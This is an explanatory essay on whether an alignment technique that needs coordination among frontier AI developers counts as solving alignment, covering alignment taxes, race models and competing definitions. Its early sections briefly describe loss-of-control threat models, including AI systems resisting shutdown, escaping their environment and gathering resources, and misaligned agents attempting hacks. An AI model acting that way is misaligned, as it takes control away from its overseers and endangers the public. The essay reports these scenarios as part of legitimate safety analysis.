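# Whether an alignment technique that needs global coordination counts as solving alignment

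## What kind of alignment technique would depend on global coordination?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, so that it does not seek power or cause harm against their wishes. An alignment technique is a method of training, designing or checking AI systems to achieve this. Most alignment research is about whether a developer who applies a technique ends up with a system that behaves as intended. But many competing organisations build AI, and nobody can make them all use the same technique. So a technique might work for every developer who applies it and still fail to protect the world, because some developers do not apply it. People who think about AI risk disagree on whether finding such a technique would count as solving the alignment problem.

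The question is hypothetical for now. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe alignment as unsolved because AI companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. They quote company leaders who agree, including one who concedes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early chatbot that produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin a user. This output was "misaligned" only in the sense that nobody intended it, and it remains unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows that enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system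 under control, though researchers dispute whether that would hold for highly capable systems.

The catastrophe at stake is loss of control, in which AI systems acting against human intentions hold most power and humans cannot correct them. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how it could build up: systems resist shutdown, escape the environment they run in, gather resources without permission or help other systems do the same, until humans are sidelined or dead. No single system has to plan all of this. Pistillo and colleagues use the term more widely, for any scenario in which humans lose control of a system, even temporarily. In that sense, loss of control has already happened. They point to a series of containable incidents in 2026 that involved all the leading AI companies, and note that misaligned agents (AI systems that act on their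 own over many steps) have tried to hack government websites and outside firms. The dispute over what counts as solving alignment is about loss of control in the narrower sense, which is much worse.

A frontier developer is an organisation able to build AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. There are few of them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as signers of a White House accord on AI. This list gives a fair idea of the American frontier developers, although Nvidia mainly makes chips. Other frontier developers work in China.

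One careless AI developer could be enough to cause widespread harm. An unsafe car harms its buyer and whoever is nearby, but an AI system that escapes its developer and gathers power harms people who never bought it, including rival developers who took every precaution. David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, called safety a common good for this reason. A developer who lowers the risk of human extinction pays for the work itself but shares the benefit with everyone, so it has too little incentive to do enough of it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competitive pressure could lead companies to underinvest in safety. Responsible development may therefore require solving collective action problems, they argued, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off.

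### Why a working technique may need others to act

The most obvious reason a technique would depend on global coordination is a high alignment tax, meaning the extra money, computation, time or lost performance needed to make a system aligned rather than leave it unaligned. In principle, the tax could range from nothing to what *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, calls "Max Tax", where aligning a system destroys all of its performance. The likely tax, according to the entry, is somewhere between. Krueger's example of an expensive precaution is keeping a human in the loop. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude sit idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. If a safety method preserved that wait and nothing else held the work up, a rival who dropped the method could finish the same sessions in a fifth of the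 time. A safe system or method is competitive if its tax is low enough for its users to keep pace with developers who skip it. When a method is not competitive, the developers who use it fall behind, and those who skip it build the strongest systems.

The alignment tax also includes time, which can make a technique depend on coordination in a way that money cannot fix. A rich developer can pay for extra computation and keep improving its systems. It cannot keep improving them if the technique requires them to stay unchanged, for instance because testing takes many months and the results hold only for the system tested. Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. At that rate, a developer that stopped for two years would miss six doublings, a factor of 64. That number is unreliable, since it extrapolates a recent trend and "capability" has no natural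 unit, but it helps explain why developers are reluctant to stop alone. In June 2026 Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to enact, but argued that it would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Huamani and Chan (2026) make the same observation about the industry as a whole in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, writing that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and that competition is a large part of why their proposals depend on mutual collaboration.

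A cheap, quick technique can also depend on global coordination if developers are willing to use it only when they can see that their rivals do. They then need verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a developer or country is doing what it agreed to do. Anthropic has taken a similar position on slowing AI development. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the company's expectation that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown would take several well-resourced companies in several countries, each able to confirm that the others had really stopped. A technique that costs almost nothing should be easier to agree on than a pause, but these developers would still need to verify that their rivals were using it.

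Cost and distrust can both keep developers from adopting an alignment technique, but they call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies, and an expensive technique can produce that situation. Showing a developer that its rivals have adopted the technique does not help, because the developer still gains by skipping it and may gain more once everyone else has slowed. Somebody has to change the payoffs, with a penalty or a subsidy. When distrust is the only obstacle, developers are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and holds back only for fear of being the only one. Reliable information about what rivals are doing can then be enough.

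Neither remedy is sure to work on a developer who simply wants to go ahead. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who cofounded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, said that too many AI companies want to race. He rejected the idea that they all wish they could slow down but feel forced to compete. If he is right, a technique that only needs mutual reassurance may attract fewer companies than their public statements suggest.

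### Even a free technique can meet a refusal

Every alignment technique needs some adoption, because it has no effect on a system whose developer doesn't apply it. This is true even of a technique with no alignment tax, meaning one that adds no expense or delay and doesn't reduce performance. Most developers would presumably use such a technique, since an AI system that does what they intend is also a better product, but some might think the danger imaginary, distrust the people who recommend the technique, or not bother. Dependence on coordination is therefore a matter of degree, and techniques differ in how much adoption they need, by whom and for how long.

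A toy calculation shows the effect of partial adoption. Suppose there are six frontier developers, and each one that skips the technique has an independent 10% chance of causing a loss of control over some period. If all six skip it, the chance of at least one loss of control is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If three skip it, the chance is about 27%, and if only one does, it is 10%. Adoption by five of the six therefore removes most of the danger, but the remaining risk is still substantial. The model is crude because it treats the developers as equally capable and gives the adopters no way to contain the one that refuses. Safe systems might help them do so, for example by finding security holes before a rogue system does, in which case 10% is too high. But if the technique is expensive, the developer that skips it saves money and may end up with the most capable system of the six, in which case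 10% could be too low.

This is why the size of a developer's lead matters. In a 2019 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that competitive techniques may require fairly mild social coordination, and that the world might survive some loss of competitiveness if the leaders in the field are willing to invest in safety. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* describes a wide range of social approaches. Researchers might coordinate to develop and distribute safe AI in preference to unsafe AI, or governments might restrict unsafe systems by international agreement. A single safety-conscious project might also keep so large a lead that it could use safe but inefficient AI, which would require almost no cooperation from its rivals. The essay is sceptical of most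 of these approaches.

Dependence on coordination is a matter of degree, but a cutoff is still useful. A technique depends on coordination if it prevents catastrophe only when all or nearly all frontier developers adopt it, slow down for it or let others check its use. This definition includes a technique that fails as soon as any of the top six developers opts out, but would normally exclude a free technique that one minor company ignores.

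### Three hypothetical methods

No existing technique is known to work on highly capable systems, so the examples below are hypothetical. Suppose each one gives any developer who meets its conditions an aligned and useful system.

**The costly method** always works, but it adds 30% to the cost of a system. A developer who spends $1.3 billion and uses the method gets an aligned version of a system that would cost $1 billion without it. A rival who spends the same amount but skips the method gets an unaligned $1.3 billion system. The rival's advantage depends on how much the extra $300 million improves the system.

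A hypothetical alignment technique, **the slow method**, requires two years of checks, and any gain in a system's capabilities during that time voids them. A single developer can meet this condition by freezing its own systems, and will then have an aligned one. But rivals that did not freeze theirs will have made two more years of progress, with no evidence that their systems are safe. The method protects the world only if all frontier developers stop increasing capabilities for those two years.

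**The inspected method** is cheap and needs no pause in development, but developers will use it only if they can confirm that their rivals do too. Any developer could apply it alone, so the need for inspection comes entirely from developers' unwillingness to go first. Confirming that a rival uses the method may be hard. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately given misaligned aims. If tests on a finished model can't show whether a rival used the method, inspectors would probably need to see how the model was trained, which companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

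### Two standards for calling the problem solved

On the method standard, alignment is solved once some developer could build advanced AI that is safe and useful, whatever others do. A method can meet this standard even if nobody chooses to use it, or if a less careful company causes a disaster.

On the outcome standard, alignment is solved only if the method prevents loss of control under the competition that actually exists. A method can meet this standard even if it imposes some burden on developers and some of them don't use it, as long as it works despite the rivals, incentives and suspicions they actually face. Carlsmith, who draws finer distinctions than these two standards, accepts that one developer might solve the problem in his sense and still be too late because less cautious rivals hold too much of the power.

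Frontier AI developers currently have no way to coordinate a slowdown or check that everyone is complying with one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. "Pacing the Frontier", as summarised by The Decoder, says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and that tools to coordinate across the frontier do not exist yet. The White House accord is a partial step. CNA reported on 3 December 2026 that its signatories, six American companies, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but auditing the safety of their models would not give Chinese and American developers a way to check each other.

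Under those conditions the two standards give opposite answers for all three methods. The costly method solves alignment on the method standard, because a developer willing to spend the extra 30% can have a safe and useful system, but not on the outcome standard, because rivals who keep the 30% can build stronger systems that nobody has aligned. The slow method gives a patient developer what it wants after two years, which satisfies the method standard, but the outcome standard depends on what everyone else builds during those two years. Every developer could adopt the inspected method at once and at almost no expense, so it also satisfies the method standard. Without a means of verification, however, nobody adopts it, and the danger is the same as before the discovery.

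On the outcome standard, a treaty with working inspections could turn the inspected method from a failure into a success without any change to the method itself. A leading developer might do the same for the costly method if its lead over its rivals were large enough and it could use that lead to contain them. Neither event would change the answer on the method standard, because the developer could already build a safe system.

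## What do existing definitions of solving alignment say about such a technique?

The method standard and the outcome standard are simplifications, and most published definitions of solving alignment fall between them. The choice of definition matters more now that some researchers think alignment is nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But a strategy that is enough for the company using it may not be enough for everyone else, so claims that alignment is nearly solved are hard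 to assess without a definition of "solved".

### Carlsmith's taxonomy

Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (February 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI with vastly better cognitive abilities than any human expert. Carlsmith starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. Only access is required, so people who could use the AI to cure cancer but choose not to still have Benefits. In his view, the alignment problem arises because pursuing Benefits can lead to a loss of control.

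Carlsmith then distinguishes four outcomes:

- **Failing:** a loss of control happens.
- **Avoiding:** there is no loss of control, and nobody builds superintelligent AI agents. This is the current situation.
- **Handling:** people build such agents without a loss of control, but cannot safely get the agents to use their main abilities. They might trust them only with mathematics research, for example.
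- **Solving:** people build such agents without a loss of control, can safely get them to use their main abilities, and so have access to the benefits.

Carlsmith calls any outcome with both Safety and Benefits a victory, and Safety alone a "costly non-failure" that he would accept if necessary. People who avoid or handle the problem rather than solve it might still get the benefits by other means, such as from AI only somewhat better than humans. A treaty that stopped everyone from building superintelligent agents would avoid the problem in his sense, so coordination could prevent failure without any alignment technique.

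Carlsmith counts alignment as solved only once somebody has built the agents and become able to use them safely, so a proven technique that nobody applies would not count. The method standard, by contrast, requires only that some developer could build a safe and useful system. Carlsmith doesn't require the agents to share human values, or even to want to help. A developer who kept them under tight security and still got their best work safely would still have solved alignment.

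### How cheap does safety have to be?

Carlsmith lists several stricter standards that he does not adopt. One is "safety at all scales", which requires developers to be in a position to scale safely to the most powerful AI agents anyone could ever build. Another, "fully competitive safety", also requires that they be able to keep pace with even extremely incautious competitors while scaling safely, which is possible only if the alignment tax is extremely low.

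"Adequately competitive safety" is a weaker standard, because the tax only has to be low enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results. A 30% tax might be adequate for a developer whose nearest rival is years behind, but not for one with five rivals close behind. Carlsmith thinks this standard is enough, and that it follows from his Safety condition, since if nobody lost control, the approach to safety must have been competitive enough.

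Carlsmith also sees some hope for incautious rivals, because nearly every developer has an incentive to avoid losing control of its own systems. Better information about the risk and shared safety techniques that make care easier might each make some of them more careful. A footnote makes an exception for anyone who wants the most powerful AI possible and does not mind what it values. His argument is stronger for developers who underestimate the danger than for those who understand it and expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

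A high tax can also make a technique fail when there are no rivals. Carlsmith distinguishes the tax on creating a safe system from the tax on using it, and gives the example of a safety method that makes a system run 1,000 times slower. At that speed its owner may no longer have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, in which case the method would fail on Benefits. Carlsmith's rough notes from 2024, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, accept smaller losses, such as AI that runs 10% slower or some delay. The costly and slow methods from the previous section have trouble because of competition, but they would probably satisfy Benefits, since both leave their users with a useful system.

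### Solved, but perhaps not for long

Two further standards concern time. Permanent safety means that a loss of control never happens. Near-term safety means that none happens for roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligent systems. Carlsmith requires neither, so a developer can solve the problem in his sense and still be too late. Rivals might have too much power, a rogue AI might already be loose, or the solution might be one that "can't scale competitively in the midst of a still-ongoing race", a description that fits the costly method.

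This is hard to reconcile with his claim that adequately competitive safety follows from Safety. If a developer's solution can't keep pace and a loss of control results, the solution was not adequately competitive, and it is unclear how the developer could have solved the problem.

Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if a developer gains safe access to superintelligence before any loss of control has happened. Near-term safety would also require that no loss of control happens for decades afterwards, and permanent safety that it never happens. On this reading, a method is adequately competitive if it gets some developer to safe access before anyone loses control, and what rivals do after that doesn't affect whether the problem was solved.

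That makes Carlsmith's position consistent, but it gives strange results for the slow method. Suppose a developer freezes its systems and begins two years of checks. If a rival loses control in month 23, the developer has failed to solve alignment, but if the rival loses control in month 25, the developer solved it in month 24. The method and the rival's recklessness are the same in both cases, so T < L depends too much on luck to be a good test of a technique.

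The cutoff is easier to defend as a way to divide up the work. From month 24 the developer has safe, superintelligent help, and Carlsmith cares most about what such help could do for the transition to advanced AI. It might design safer successors, deal with dangers from incautious developers, or improve coordination between them. He leaves the success of those efforts out of his definition partly to keep his essays on technical matters, and partly because he thinks ordinary usage separates aligning a superintelligence from doing things with it. He also finds some ways of stabilising the world frightening, such as large amounts of top-down control. He says that solving the problem in his sense is very far from enough to prevent a loss of control, even in the near term. The cutoff is therefore reasonable for a research programme, but anyone who takes "solved" to mean that the danger has passed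 will be misled.

Carlsmith's 2024 notes were closer to the outcome standard. *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* lists competitiveness among the components of a safety goal, and requires techniques competitive enough that no other actor causes an AI takeover by building less safe systems. The notes attach no date to this condition. Carlsmith also says that, strictly speaking, developers need no "verification", by which he means a developer's own confidence that its system is safe, not inspection by outsiders. Such confidence does not help the inspected method, because a developer could have it without knowing what its rivals were doing.

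Later in the same series, Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, found a separate place for coordination. He divides the challenge into a "problem profile", the technical facts that nature sets, and a "competence profile", the range of problems that civilisation would survive. One of his examples of a technical fact is how much competitiveness developers lose by keeping an AI's reasoning legible to humans. Competence includes the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, through individual caution, government enforcement, or voluntary agreements with credible checks. The chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over possible problems:

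P(avoid failure) = Σ P(problem) × P(avoid failure | problem)

On this scheme, the method's 30% penalty is part of the problem, and developers' willingness to accept it is part of civilisation's competence. A treaty would raise that competence without changing the problem. The scheme describes a technique that needs coordination better than "solved" or "unsolved" does, because it separates the two sources of danger. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has since written an essay about holding back, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

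### Is the definition too broad?

A reader of the 2024 notes thought that Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment required too much. It seemed to imply that alignment would be unsolved if superintelligent agents tried to help their users but people missed out on the benefits because of misuse or a catastrophic failure to coordinate. Carlsmith replied that the definition requires only that people have access to the benefits, not that they obtain them, and that he had chosen this condition with misuse in mind.

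Carlsmith's reply deals with benefits that people fail to collect, but it doesn't help when the coordination failure leads to a loss of control. Suppose all six frontier developers know the inspected method, none will be the first to use it, and one loses control of a system built without it. This is a failure on Safety, so access to benefits doesn't change the result. Carlsmith would have to say that humanity failed on alignment, although every developer knew how to align its systems. Someone who holds the method standard would find this too broad, for much the same reason the reader did.

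The reader also wanted to exclude cases where people get useful work out of AI only through intense control. Carlsmith answered that good behaviour, in humans too, nearly always comes from a mixture of motives and limited options. But he conceded that it would be odd to call alignment solved if the AIs would kill their operators at the first good opportunity. He wondered whether he should instead talk about solving the existential risk from power-seeking AI, which was what he cared about. That name would fit the outcome standard better, because a rival's systems contribute to the risk as much as one's own.

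Another reader asked what would stop somebody from building a wild superintelligence after somebody else had built a tame one, and answered that only world domination would, either by a human regime that banned or regulated unsafe AI forever or by the tame superintelligence itself. This answer omits milder remedies, including the shared techniques and better information that Carlsmith later suggested, but it is a fair challenge to any definition that counts alignment as solved once the first developer succeeds.

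### Definitions that leave rivals out

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He defines the alignment problem as how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned in this sense. His definition does not involve rivals. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he gave the same definition under the more specific name "intent alignment".

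Christiano's definition is about motives, not knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI may also build an unaligned one by mistake while trying to build an aligned one. So people could lose control of AI even if every operator had an aligned system. Christiano preferred a narrower definition than others used because he thought the problems it left out were less urgent and would probably need different techniques. He also cares whether alignment techniques are competitive, as his 2019 comment shows, but he doesn't make that part of what "aligned" means.

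Christiano also distinguishes alignment from the wider problem of controlling an AI that may want something else, for example by locking it in a secure box. Boxing a superintelligence that did excellent work only because it had no alternative could count as solving alignment under Carlsmith's definition, but not under Christiano's.

An AI that does what its operator wants can still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with society's and take account of everyone affected. They class Christiano's definition as largely about direct alignment. In one of their examples, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays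 Mark, the system has failed on direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the failure is one of social alignment, even though the software and the harm can be the same.

Korinek and Balwit consider competition compatible with social alignment. Society accepts that two companies may take customers from each other if they obey the law and consumers benefit. But some goals have nearly universal support, including basic AI safety to avoid human extinction, and a system that is socially aligned at the level of the whole world has to respect that goal. Since an operator may not care about harm to others, Korinek and Balwit turn to governance through social norms, legal requirements, taxes and subsidies.

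In their usual case of social misalignment, the AI obeys its operator and others suffer. A coordination-dependent technique doesn't quite fit that case. When a developer skips the costly method and loses control, the AI doesn't obey its operator either, so direct alignment fails first. The social failure is the developer's decision to save 30% and expose everyone else to the risk. Requiring the method by law, or taxing developers who skip it, would address that decision.

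### The definitions applied to the three methods

The table below applies these definitions to the three hypothetical methods. It assumes that the systems are superintelligent and that several developers are racing and cannot inspect one another. Only the verdict on the costly method in the first row is close to something the definition's author wrote. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

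| Definition | Costly method | Slow method | Inspected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's "solving" | Solved, if one developer pays the 30% and succeeds before anyone loses control. It need not keep pace afterwards. | Solved, if nobody loses control during the two years (inferred). Later events do not count. | Unsolved while every developer waits (inferred). Nobody has built the safe system. |
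| Adequately competitive safety, with no cutoff date | Unsolved (inferred). Rivals who save the 30% can build stronger, unaligned systems. | Unsolved (inferred). Rivals spend the two years building systems that nobody has shown to be safe. | Unsolved (inferred). The method is cheap, but developers build less safe systems anyway. |
| Fully competitive safety | Unsolved (inferred). A 30% tax is not extremely low. | Unsolved (inferred). A frozen developer cannot keep pace with an incautious one. | Solved, if one developer uses it and it works at every level of capability (inferred). It costs too little to slow that developer down. |
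| Intent alignment and direct alignment | Solved once a developer uses it (inferred). The system pursues its operator's aims, whatever it cost. | Solved after two years (inferred). What rivals have built does not affect this system's aims. | Solved once a developer uses it (inferred). Its rivals' choices are irrelevant. |
| Social alignment, at world level | Unsolved (inferred). Developers who skip it put everyone at risk to save money. | Unsolved (inferred). Developers who refuse to wait put everyone at risk to gain time. | Unsolved (inferred). Developers who will not go first leave everyone at risk. |

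Near-term safety would give the same verdicts as adequately competitive safety if the loss of control came within a few decades.

The inspected method meets the standard of fully competitive safety, because a developer that adopted it first could keep up with anybody. But it can fail the weaker standard of adequately competitive safety, because a rival that still refused to use it could cause a loss of control. This is odd because Carlsmith presents fully competitive safety as the limiting case of adequately competitive safety, so a technique that meets the stricter standard should also meet the weaker one. Both standards concern the size of the alignment tax. That suits the costly and slow methods, whose users fall behind, but a low tax doesn't help when developers hold back because they don't trust each other.

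## How costly can a technique be before its use depends on an agreement?

A technique with a small alignment tax might spread without any agreement, while one with a very large tax might need a treaty. Paul Christiano made a rough guess at the threshold in his Arbital essay on technical and social approaches to AI safety. He thinks any solution needs both technical and social progress, but more of one can make up for less of the other.

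Christiano calls an AI system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system people could build with available technology. He calls it safe if it applies its efforts the way its users would want, so that they keep effective control over most of the money and influence it gains. Both properties come in degrees. A system that costs twice as much as the cheapest system for the same task is 50% efficient, and a system that diverts a tenth of its output to its own goals is 90% safe. The method from the earlier examples that adds 30% to a system's cost would be safe and about 77% efficient.

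If developers can build systems that are both efficient and safe, Christiano thinks the most serious concerns go away however badly society coordinates. If society coordinates so well that nobody invests in unsafe systems, the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems doesn't matter. For the cases in between, he guesses that society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold gap. He doesn't derive these guesses, and they leave the wide range between them undecided. The costly method falls within that range, much nearer to the 10% end.

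A small efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI systems might require very little coordination. Christiano expects researchers to prefer working for projects they think benefit humanity, which would slightly hinder unsafe projects. If unsafe systems were only modestly more efficient, regulation in the most efficient jurisdictions could be enough, without an international agreement. But he would be surprised if international politics could block unsafe systems that were many times more efficient, and he compares the task to nuclear disarmament.

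How much inefficiency society can cope with affects which technical work is most valuable. Suppose society has an 80% chance of coping if safe systems are 90% efficient, and a 10% chance if they are 10% efficient. Raising efficiency from 10% to 90% then adds 70 percentage points to the chance of coping. Raising it from 1% to 10% adds at most 10 points, because the chance is still only 10% at the end. Christiano concludes that researchers should aim for a good technical solution but need not insist on a perfect one.

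### How fast does an efficiency gap compound?

Christiano worries about large productivity gaps because resources invested in unsafe systems would grow faster than everything else. He estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply the relative influence of unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 per decade. The lower figure compares the advantage with average economic growth, and the higher one with the return on other capital investments.

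He doesn't show his working, so the following is a reconstruction and may differ from what he did. Suppose ordinary investment grows at a rate g per year, and unsafe investment grows k times as fast. After t years, the size of unsafe investment relative to ordinary investment has multiplied by

exp((k − 1)gt)

With k = 10 and t = 10, a growth rate of 3.8% gives a factor of about 30, and 7.7% gives about 1,000. Those are plausible rates for world economic growth and for returns on capital, so the formula fits his description. At the higher rate, unsafe systems that began with 0.1% of investment would have about half of it ten years later.

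Small advantages look harmless by comparison. For a 10% advantage (k = 1.1), the factor over a decade is only 1.04 to 1.08. For the 30% advantage that developers gain by skipping the costly method, it is 1.12 to 1.26. Unsafe systems that began with 0.1% of investment would then still have less than 0.13% after a decade, which would give governments plenty of time to respond.

There are two reasons to distrust this result. First, advanced AI might make the whole economy grow much faster. If ordinary investment doubled every year, a 10% advantage would double relative influence over a decade, and a 30% advantage would multiply it by 8. Second, the formula only covers a gradual loss of influence, and slow growth gives no protection against a single system that escapes.

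### When a delay matters more than the cost

The growth calculation also assumes that advantages have time to compound. In a race decided by who arrives first, a short delay can matter more than a large running cost. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance (how well a system does relevant tasks), cost (how cheap it is to build and run) and date (how soon developers can have it). In one of his scenarios, an AI project's systems improve so rapidly that the project gains decisive power over everyone else. A rival loses to it even with a system that is twice as capable and half the price, because that system takes 100 days longer to build.

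His scenario of a gradual economic takeover is much closer to Christiano's calculation. Billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, so a delay of 100 days hardly matters. The cheapest and most capable designs win, so the costly method would do badly, but a technique that took longer to develop and then cost nothing to run might do well.

An extra cost also causes some delay, because a developer with a fixed budget can do less research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), offers a way to estimate the delay. It models a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months. Halving the share of computation that goes to research extends it only to about 22 months, because the total supply of computation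 doubles every six months and the speed of research grows only with the square root of the computation used.

If a safety method makes research k times as expensive throughout the takeoff, Gan's formula implies that it will last

T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√k) months

The table applies this to three sizes of tax, alongside the growth calculation. Neither column is a forecast, because Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and describes the model's numbers as illustrative.

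| Extra cost of the safe system | Growth in unsafe systems' relative influence over ten years | Delay to an 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 to 1.08 times | About 2 weeks |
| 30% (the costly method) | 1.12 to 1.26 times | About 6 weeks |
| Tenfold | 30 to 1,000 times | About 15 months |

A developer six months ahead of its nearest unsafe rival would still be ahead after a six-week delay, but one only a month ahead would not. The slow method, which requires a developer to freeze its systems for two years, looks much worse. In Gan's model, a two-year freeze at the start of the takeoff delays its end by a little over a year, because computation keeps accumulating during the freeze. A freeze just before the end delays it by the full two years. A sevenfold increase in research costs would cause the first delay and a 32-fold increase would cause the second, so the slow method is closer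 to Christiano's tenfold gap than to his 10% one.

A very fast takeoff can sometimes allow a higher alignment tax. Christiano points out that if AI went from obscure to radically superhuman in days or weeks, the first developer might take over the world before anyone caught up. It could then use a system ten times less efficient and take ten weeks instead of one. This works only if no competitor is close behind, and Christiano did not think the scenario very likely.

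### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

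A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

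s = μ/(en)

unless μ is at least en, when every team takes full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 83% for six. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk for two teams disappears, and the risk for six falls to 67%.

A high μ means that a team gains little by skipping precautions compared with the differences in capability between teams, which is roughly what a low alignment tax means. Full precautions set a team back 1 point in the race, and capabilities range over μ points. Teams therefore adopt full precautions without any agreement if that loss is at most 1/(en) of the range, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. For six teams, the limit is a sixth of the range at maximum enmity and a third at half that enmity. The limit is lower when there are more developers or when they mind losing to each other more. Armstrong and colleagues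 do not present their result as a limit on the tax, but it follows from their formula.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any team's capability. It rises to 33% when each team knows only its own, and to 42% when both teams know both capabilities. The leading team then knows its lead, Δ, and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions.

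This may not count against inspections, for two reasons. First, the teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities, whereas the inspected method needs information about each other's precautions, though inspectors might find it hard to reveal one without the other. Second, the teams choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. They find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Frontier developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so repeated adjustment seems more realistic than a single choice.

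Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms' behaviour depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they might race or hold back. When it is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. So self-interested developers might accept a large tax without an agreement if they recognised a large danger to their own profits, but they might refuse a much smaller tax if they underestimated that danger.

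### What developers pay now

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned version of the system. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike suggests expressing a performance tax as the extra computation needed to regain the lost performance. If a system has to make two attempts at every task to match its unaligned version, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, the same as for the costly method. (Leike puts this example at 40%, apparently counting the original attempt as an extra one.)

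Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another developer. This is compatible with Christiano's view that society can probably handle a 10% gap, because Leike is asking whether a company would accept the tax voluntarily, while Christiano allows for regulation and other help. A technique with a 10% tax might therefore need only a little enforcement.

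The acceptable tax also depends on what a system is for. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI that does alignment research, because it doesn't have to compete for customers. If the research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. But delaying the research would still be harmful if other AI systems kept improving in the meantime.

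The best-known early figures, now mainly of historical interest, come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike guessed that the development tax was 5–20% of the cost of GPT-3. The process took about nine months at first, and later about three. In some respects the tax was negative, since people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

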